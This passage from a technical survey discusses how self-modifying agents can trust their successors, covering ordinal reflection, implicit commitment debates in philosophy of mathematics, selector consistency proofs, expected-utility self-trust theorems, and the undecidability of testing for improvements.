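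The agents can't draw this conclusion. As Nate Soares described them, they allow that their theory might be inconsistent after the κth step, and don't mind because their goal does not extend beyond it. This attitude is odd but better than the false belief that the soundness waterfall requires. An agent using S₀ concludes that the countdown ends because ZFC has a contradiction, whereas an agent using T_κ has no opinion about how long the countdown is. Parametric polymorphism also restricts goals much as the consistency waterfall does. The designer has to express the goal as a condition on each time step, which again rules out "the button is eventually pressed".

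### Kosoy's transfinite version

In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy tried to remove both the restriction on goals and the finite countdown. She was working on a measure of intelligence that counts proofs about an agent, and wanted agents that could prove useful bounds on their expected utility. An agent can't do this if utility depends only on the first κ steps and it knows nothing about κ.

Kosoy's first change was to stop treating κ as a time limit. Instead, the agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than a given number n. The agent may act once it has proved "if κ is greater than n, this action serves the goal" and the oracle has confirmed that κ is greater than n. The goal need not mention time. The oracle always answers yes, but the agent reasons as though κ were a finite number. It therefore concludes that the answers will eventually change, and that some later agent will be unable to build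 a successor as capable as itself. Kosoy called this belief a "delusion".

Kosoy's second change was meant to remove the delusion by letting κ stand for an ordinal. She fixed a computable ordinal α and a system of notations for the ordinals below it. If the theory proves φ, then φ holds with any notation for a smaller ordinal in place of κ. The agent can ask the oracle whether κ's ordinal exceeds a given one. Kosoy reasoned that an agent would know the chain is infinite once it had confirmed that the ordinal is at least ω. At ω+1, it would also know that its successor will know this, and at ω·2, that all its successors will. At ω·3, it would know that they will all know that about one another.

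The choice of α remained open. Kosoy guessed that it should match the proof-theoretic ordinal of the agent's own theory extended with the assumption that κ's ordinal lies above every smaller one in the system. She expected an agent to gain little from ordinals beyond those its theory can handle.

Soares objected that the chain still couldn't be infinite, because an agent of this kind would believe the world is safe only as long as its successors can keep moving down from κ's ordinal. He also asked how the agent would prove that κ is greater than n. An axiom stating this for every n would make the theory inconsistent. A condition that the agent can prove for each n but not in general would be the soundness waterfall again.

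Kosoy replied that the agent never proves the condition. Its program lets it act after the oracle's answer, much as the autonomous agents described earlier adopt a theory under a rule they can't justify. She also said that the ordinals don't descend, because the oracle's answers shift by one with each generation to compensate. Soares at first suspected that the system reduced to the original parametric polymorphism. After Kosoy pointed out that her proof assumed nothing about the goal, he guessed that the agents would put off pressing the button forever.

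Kosoy agreed that they would, but did not consider this a severe problem. She argued that it disappears for any goal where each failure becomes certain at some finite time. In one of her examples, the agent has to output m²+1 at every step m, or output 0 at the first step where it departs from this pattern. Any violation is visible as soon as it happens. Her reply is reasonable, but it restricts goals again, because for computable histories, a goal whose every failure shows up in finite time is a Π1 goal.

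The ordinal version failed because of the error at limit ordinals mentioned earlier, which Kosoy acknowledged in a note at the top of her post. To compensate for the loss in the reflection principle, each successor proves its theorems with κ raised by one. The parent then applies reflection with κ lowered by one, and the two changes cancel. This works for every natural number κ greater than 0, but it fails at a limit ordinal such as ω. There, reflection gives the parent conclusions about κ = 5 or κ = 1,000, but none of these values becomes ω when raised by one.

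Starting from an ordinal that isn't a limit delays the problem by only finitely many generations. Every infinite ordinal is a limit plus a finite number, so an agent at ω·2+5 can subtract one only five times before it reaches ω·2. Kosoy kept the earlier version, in which κ is a number.

### The price of an endless chain

Each of the waterfalls depends on a sentence that its agents can't prove, and Kosoy criticised the choice of that sentence as arbitrary. This matters little in practice for the consistency waterfall. If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, the chain would end at the generation whose number codes the contradiction, and the theories before it would be PA with finitely many consistency statements added, which anyone who trusts PA would accept. The chain would also be extremely long, because even a proof of only a thousand characters, stored as a computer file and read as a single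 number, gives a number with about 2,400 digits.

The restriction on goals is a more serious drawback. Avoiding a specified harm is a Π1 goal, but an agent that does nothing may also achieve it. Discounted utility is better because it lets an agent prove that an action is at least as good as the fallback over the whole future. But no agent in the consistency waterfall can rely on its successor's proof that something will eventually happen. A designer who needs that kind of trust might do better with the finite countdown from 10^61 described earlier, which provides full reflection at each rewrite.

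The lack of an internal proof that the chain continues matters less for safety than for progress. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the parent must also prove that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. If a later agent finds no successor it can approve, it uses its fallback, and the guarantee its ancestors relied on still holds. But an agent whose plans depend on improvements a million generations away has no single proof covering all generations that its descendants will be able to approve those improvements.

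## What an agent must accept without proof

The first agent in each of these chains uses a theory that it can't prove sound. Its designers have to accept the theory before they build the agent, and no later agent can supply the proof. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about what entitles a person who accepts a theory to believe that it is sound. The answer also affects whether an agent could have good grounds for taking that step.

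### The implicit commitment thesis

Feferman wrote in 1991 that reflection principles generate ever larger systems whose acceptability is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Walter Dean later named this view the implicit commitment thesis. According to the thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to certain statements that the axioms don't prove, such as the theory's consistency. If the thesis is right, the step from PA to PA + RFN(PA) needs no new evidence.

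The natural argument for the thesis, as in the first section, is that true axioms have only true consequences. To formalize this, one adds a truth predicate to PA, with axioms for how truth interacts with "not", "and" and "every", and allows induction on statements about truth. The enlarged theory proves that every theorem of PA is true. But Brauer (2022) points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that the commitment is then explicit in the truth axioms, and that one needs a reason to accept those axioms.

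Brauer's own argument uses mathematical certainty, which a person has when there are no mathematical grounds for doubt:

1. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of S but has grounds for doubting "if S proves φ, then φ".
2. There must then be a plausible scenario in which S proves φ but φ is false.
3. Since φ follows from the axioms, at least one axiom would also be false in that scenario.
4. The person would therefore have grounds for doubting the axioms, which contradicts the assumption that they are certain.

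The person must know the axioms under a description and recognise that it covers only claims they accept. The earlier program, which lists the axioms of PA but adds 0 = 1 if some number fails a check, does not meet this condition unless the person already knows that no number fails the check.

The argument applies again once the reflection axioms are in the theory, so certainty carries over from each step to the next. Brauer concludes that nobody can be certain that a mechanical list of axioms yields exactly the mathematically certain claims. Anyone certain of that would also be certain that the axioms are consistent, which the axioms don't prove.

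The argument has two gaps when applied to agents. It establishes only local reflection, and Brauer takes no position on uniform reflection, which a parent generally needs when its successor has unlimited options. It also requires certainty, because if justified belief were enough, the argument would imply that nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. Yet Gottlob Frege arguably had good reasons for the axioms that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902. Designers who start an agent with ZFC may also have good reasons, but few would say that doubt is impossible.

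Leon Horsten's defence requires less. Mathematical inquiry that relies on a theory presupposes that the theory is consistent, and Horsten holds that people engaged in such inquiry are entitled by default to its presuppositions. This entitlement covers theories that are less than certain, but Brauer notes that an entitlement is usually thought weaker than a justification. Halbach (2026) is more critical, arguing in the lecture slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that soundness needs a proof because logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. Halbach would not accept Horsten's argument as a substitute for that proof.

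### Reflection from two weaker principles

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection without appealing to certainty or entitlement. They start from two principles about what a theory commits a person to, which they had studied in *A theory of implicit commitment*:

- Invariance: if a fast program turns every proof in T into a proof in T′, and a very weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then anyone who accepts T′ has all the commitments of someone who accepts T.
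- Reflection: if the same weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then anyone who accepts T is committed to "φ(n) holds for every n".

Either principle seems harmless alone. Invariance holds if a person's only commitments are the theorems of T. For a theory such as PA, whose axioms follow a fixed pattern, the general statements that the other principle supplies prove nothing new. Together, however, they yield uniform reflection:

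1. For all numbers p and n, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)". If p does code such a proof, T proves φ(n). If it doesn't, a finite check shows this.
2. Let T′ be T with all these statements as extra axioms. They were already theorems, and the weak theory can verify this, so by Invariance the two theories bring the same commitments.
3. The weak theory can also verify that T′ has one of these axioms for every p and n. By the second principle, anyone who accepts T′ is committed to the general statement covering every p and n, which is the uniform reflection axiom for φ.
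4. Anyone who accepts T therefore has this commitment too.

*Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) examines Cezary Cieśliński's theory of believability, which takes a similar approach. Under one of its rules, a general statement is believable if every numerical instance of it is provably believable.

Weaver's argument in the first section showed that no consistent theory can always go from "T proves every instance" to the general statement. Łełyk and Nicolai allow this step only when the instances are axioms, but Invariance lets them turn a suitable family of theorems into axioms first. A sceptic can therefore accept either the restricted step or Invariance and reject the other. They might reject Invariance, for example, because they think a person's commitments depend on which axioms that person adopted. The derivation doesn't refute this sceptic, but it shows what they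 have to deny.

### Accepting a theory and going no further

Dean objects that a person can accept a theory for reasons that don't support anything stronger, and he calls such a theory epistemically stable. If PA is stable for someone, that person can coherently accept PA without accepting its reflection principle. Colclough (2024) treats this possibility as incompatible with the implicit commitment thesis.

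One of Dean's examples is the finitism that William Tait described in 1981. Tait's finitist builds particular functions on numbers step by step, and Tait argued that the theorems this justifies are exactly those of primitive recursive arithmetic. Brauer replies that the finitist can accept each axiom of that theory but can't survey them all, because describing the whole list requires a general concept of function, which finitism lacks. Brauer's version of the thesis requires an agent to accept the theory under a single description, which the finitist therefore never does.

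The other example is Daniel Isaacson's claim that PA is complete for purely arithmetical truth. Isaacson holds that a person who understands the natural numbers can see that PA's axioms are true without knowing anything else. To see that Gödel's sentence γ is true, they also need the concept of a proof in PA and the knowledge that PA is consistent. Brauer partly concedes this. A very intelligent animal might understand PA's axioms and reason from them without any general concept of proof, and it would have no commitment to reflection. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to those who have the concept.

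An agent that reads its successor's source code and reasons about what the successor can prove clearly meets this restriction, at least in how it functions. But its only reason for accepting its axioms may be that its designers installed them. Philosophers distinguish believing a theory from accepting it as a useful instrument, and Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that instrumental acceptance brings weaker commitments than belief.

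Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, try to reconcile the two sides. They argue that accepting a theory always brings a fixed core of commitments, plus others that depend on why one accepted it. According to Brauer, the core is roughly a theory of truth that proves no new arithmetical statements. Such a core would leave someone like Isaacson free to stop at PA. It also wouldn't help a parent agent, because a truth theory that adds no arithmetic to PA can't prove that PA is consistent.

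Dean also observes that reflection principles are equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction. Anyone who accepts PA would then be committed to induction up to ε₀, the assumption Gentzen needed to prove PA consistent. Brauer doesn't find this implausible, but it is a lot to attribute to someone who has only agreed to the usual axioms for addition, multiplication and induction.

### Commitment at the limit ordinals

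Suppose the thesis is right about each step. Someone who accepts PA = T₀ is then committed to T₁, then to T₂, and so on. T_ω has only the axioms of these theories, so they are committed to every one of its axioms. To reach ω+1, however, they need to accept T_ω as a whole. Being committed to each Tₙ separately doesn't automatically commit them to "for every n, Tₙ is sound".

Most people who followed the argument for the first few steps would see that it works for every n and accept the general claim. In doing so, they would be reflecting on the implicit commitment thesis itself as well as on PA. Weaver argued in the same way against the standard limit on predicative reasoning. If this reasoning is allowed at ω, it is hard to forbid it at later limits where the same argument justifies every earlier step. Beyond ω, the person must also recognise that a notation is correct. Łełyk and Nicolai's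 iteration runs along an ordinal whose description is already given, so it doesn't explain how the person knows this.

Halbach gives an example in which the steps are individually plausible but lead to a contradiction. It starts with PA and a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including sentences about truth. The axioms state that "not A" is true exactly when A isn't, and similarly for "and" and "every". This theory proves only arithmetical statements that PA already proves. Each further level adds the axiom that everything the previous level proves is true:

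- At every finite level, all the arithmetical theorems are true.
- The theory at ω combines these levels, so its arithmetical theorems are true as well. But for some property P involving truth, it proves that P holds of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on, and also that P fails for some number.
- The theory at ω+1 is inconsistent.

Someone committed to each next level, and to continuing past the limit, would be committed to every sentence. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. A person can accept a theory that looks reasonable and discover that they had been implicitly committed to a contradiction.

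The inconsistency does not depend on the predicate's application to sentences about truth, since Halbach has another example without this feature. It uses an endless series of truth predicates, like the waterfall in the previous section but without the extra condition. The theory's arithmetical theorems are also true, yet adding uniform reflection for it makes it inconsistent.

Neither example casts doubt on the progression that starts from PA. All its sentences are about the natural numbers, and if PA is sound, the axioms at every correct notation are true of them. Halbach's theories have no interpretation over the ordinary natural numbers that makes all their axioms, including those about truth, true at every level. A person who accepts T_ω because it describes the natural numbers correctly can go on to ω+1 for the same reason, but someone who has only approved each finite level in turn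 has no comparable reason to continue. A program with the rule "add reflection for whatever you have accepted so far" would also lack such a reason, and whether it stayed consistent would depend on the theory its designers gave it.

Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". In his account, people assume that a theory describes some structure, or add a theory of truth to it, and sketch a soundness proof, then forget the extra assumptions and attribute the result to the original theory. That seems right about the proofs, though Brauer's argument gives someone who is certain of PA good reason to take at least the first step. The dispute matters less than one might expect for agents that act on proofs, because even if accepting PA makes it irrational to doubt RFN(PA), Löb's theorem prevents an agent that uses PA from proving it. The designers would have to add RFN(PA) as an axiom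 or program the agent to add it.

### Consistency one derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can establish its own consistency if the proof takes a different form from a proof of Con(PA), which is a single sentence about all numbers. His selector proofs use a program that takes any number d and produces a proof in PA that d does not code a derivation of 0 = 1.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes a simple program that takes d and produces a proof in PA that d does not code a PA derivation of 0 = 1. The program first checks whether d codes such a derivation. If it does not, the program turns the check into a proof in PA. If it does, PA is inconsistent, and the program uses the contradiction to prove the required sentence anyway. PA can verify that this always works, but the method also works for inconsistent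 theories, so its success is no evidence of consistency.

Artemov's program examines the derivation itself:

1. It reads d and finds how complex the formulas in it are.
2. Arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences at once, but PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. The program picks a definition that covers every formula in d.
3. It writes a proof in PA that each line of d is true under this definition. Since 0 = 1 is false, d doesn't derive it.

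Grobner extends the method to ZF and to every theory that adds a mechanical list of axioms to PA or ZF in the same language. The program collects the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses and proves them consistent, which theories like PA and ZF can do for any finite selection of their own axioms.

This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the definition of truth changes with the derivation. A single proof of Con(PA) along these lines would need one definition that covers every derivation, which Tarski's theorem rules out. PA already proves each separate result, so adding them all as axioms yields no new theorems, and the enlarged theory is still consistent with the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

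Grobner places selector proofs "just below" uniform reflection, because a single procedure handles every derivation but doesn't lead from "PA proves φ" to φ. This placement reflects how uniform the method is and is a poor guide to its strength. Con(PA) is far weaker than uniform reflection, and adding all the selector results to PA yields no new theorems.

A parent considering a successor that also uses PA gains almost nothing from a selector proof. Once the successor hands over a derivation that an action is good, the selector proof shows that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1, but the parent could see that by reading the last line. The parent can also check the derivation and adopt its conclusion. But it still has no reason to approve the successor before the derivations exist, because that requires a statement about all of them at once.

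A parent programmed to count a selector proof as sufficient grounds for trust could end up trusting a successor whose theory is inconsistent and therefore proves every action good. Grobner's result covers every suitable extension of PA and doesn't require the extension to be consistent. It also covers PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, a theory that proves its own inconsistency and still has a selector proof of its own consistency.

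### Trust based on expected utility

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof. Their agents maximize expected utility, and an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't strictly prefer to modify that self. An agent's policy assigns an action to each possible observation. Some actions modify the agent by changing its response to other observations. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

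The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent evaluates a response using the beliefs it had before making the observation, so it does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. If utility depends only on the agent's behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy with self-modifications, because a policy that produces the same behaviour without them has the same utility. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a judgement it can't predict.

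In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too. It would do better to choose green now if it could also force its later self to choose green.

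Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of that policy's actions. The agent then has no reason to modify itself, but they call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Their main theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

- Limited Self-Modification: each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a modification.
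- Fine-Grained Fairness: a modification is worth as much as its harmless counterpart would be if the agent were going to give the new response anyway.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose whichever response has the highest expected utility, though it need not know which response that is.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response its later self judges best is also part of the best combination of a present action and a later response.
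- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the later response is whichever one the agent's own calculation picks out as part of the best combination, the agent expects to do at least as well as with the best combination it could specify now.

Under these assumptions, no modification is strictly better than leaving the later self alone. Consider a modification that would install the response b:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it is worth as much as its counterpart together with b.
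2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a non-modifying action now and some response later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it takes some non-modifying action now and its calculation picks the later response.
4. By Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, this is the response that its later self will give anyway. So some non-modifying action is worth at least as much as the modification.

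Faith in Joint Argmax is an assumption with the same role that a reflection axiom has for an agent that acts on proofs. The reflection axiom lets a parent conclude that an action is good once its successor has proved it good. With Faith in Joint Argmax, an agent that knows its later self will choose whatever it calculates is best can conclude that it will do as well as if it had chosen the best response itself. The assumption rules out a kind of self-doubt that would otherwise lead the agent to fix its response in advance. Suppose that one later response is worth 10 and another 6, and the agent gives its later self an 80% chance of working out which is better. It then values leaving the choice open at about 9.2, so it prefers to install the better response now.

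Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' system can represent these without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

A reflection axiom for a sound theory lets the parent infer that its successor's conclusions are true. The theorem's guarantee instead concerns the agent's own expectations, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs or a harmful goal can meet every assumption and keep both. Designers who rely on the theorem must still decide whether the agent's initial beliefs and goal are acceptable.

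It also does not yet cover unlimited self-improvement, since each modification changes only one response. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit can be relaxed considerably, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never observes all the consequences.

### No test approves exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can approve a proposed change exactly when it is an improvement, so designers cannot use such a test to avoid these assumptions. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. If the current program scores 0 and the test always reaches a decision, one can write a replacement that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test approves it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects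 it. This replacement is an improvement exactly when the test rejects it, so the test is wrong about it either way.

The candidate refers to its own code the same way the programs in Turing's notations do. Moser and colleagues say the result is close to Rice's classical theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that improvement is undecidable in general. A test that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time doesn't help either, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority answer.

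A test can avoid bad approvals by accepting only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model do. However strong its theory is, such a test misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list all the changes the test would accept, but no program can list all the real improvements, since the current program may score 0 only because it runs forever. So even without the Löbian obstacle, an agent that insists on proof would have to pass up some good changes.

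A time limit makes a perfect test possible, but only for performance within the limit. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks its solution to another. After five updates, all of which pass the test, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the real score, the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed, has fallen from 10 to 5. A test that required proof of improvement in the real score would reject these updates, provided the theory behind its proofs is sound.
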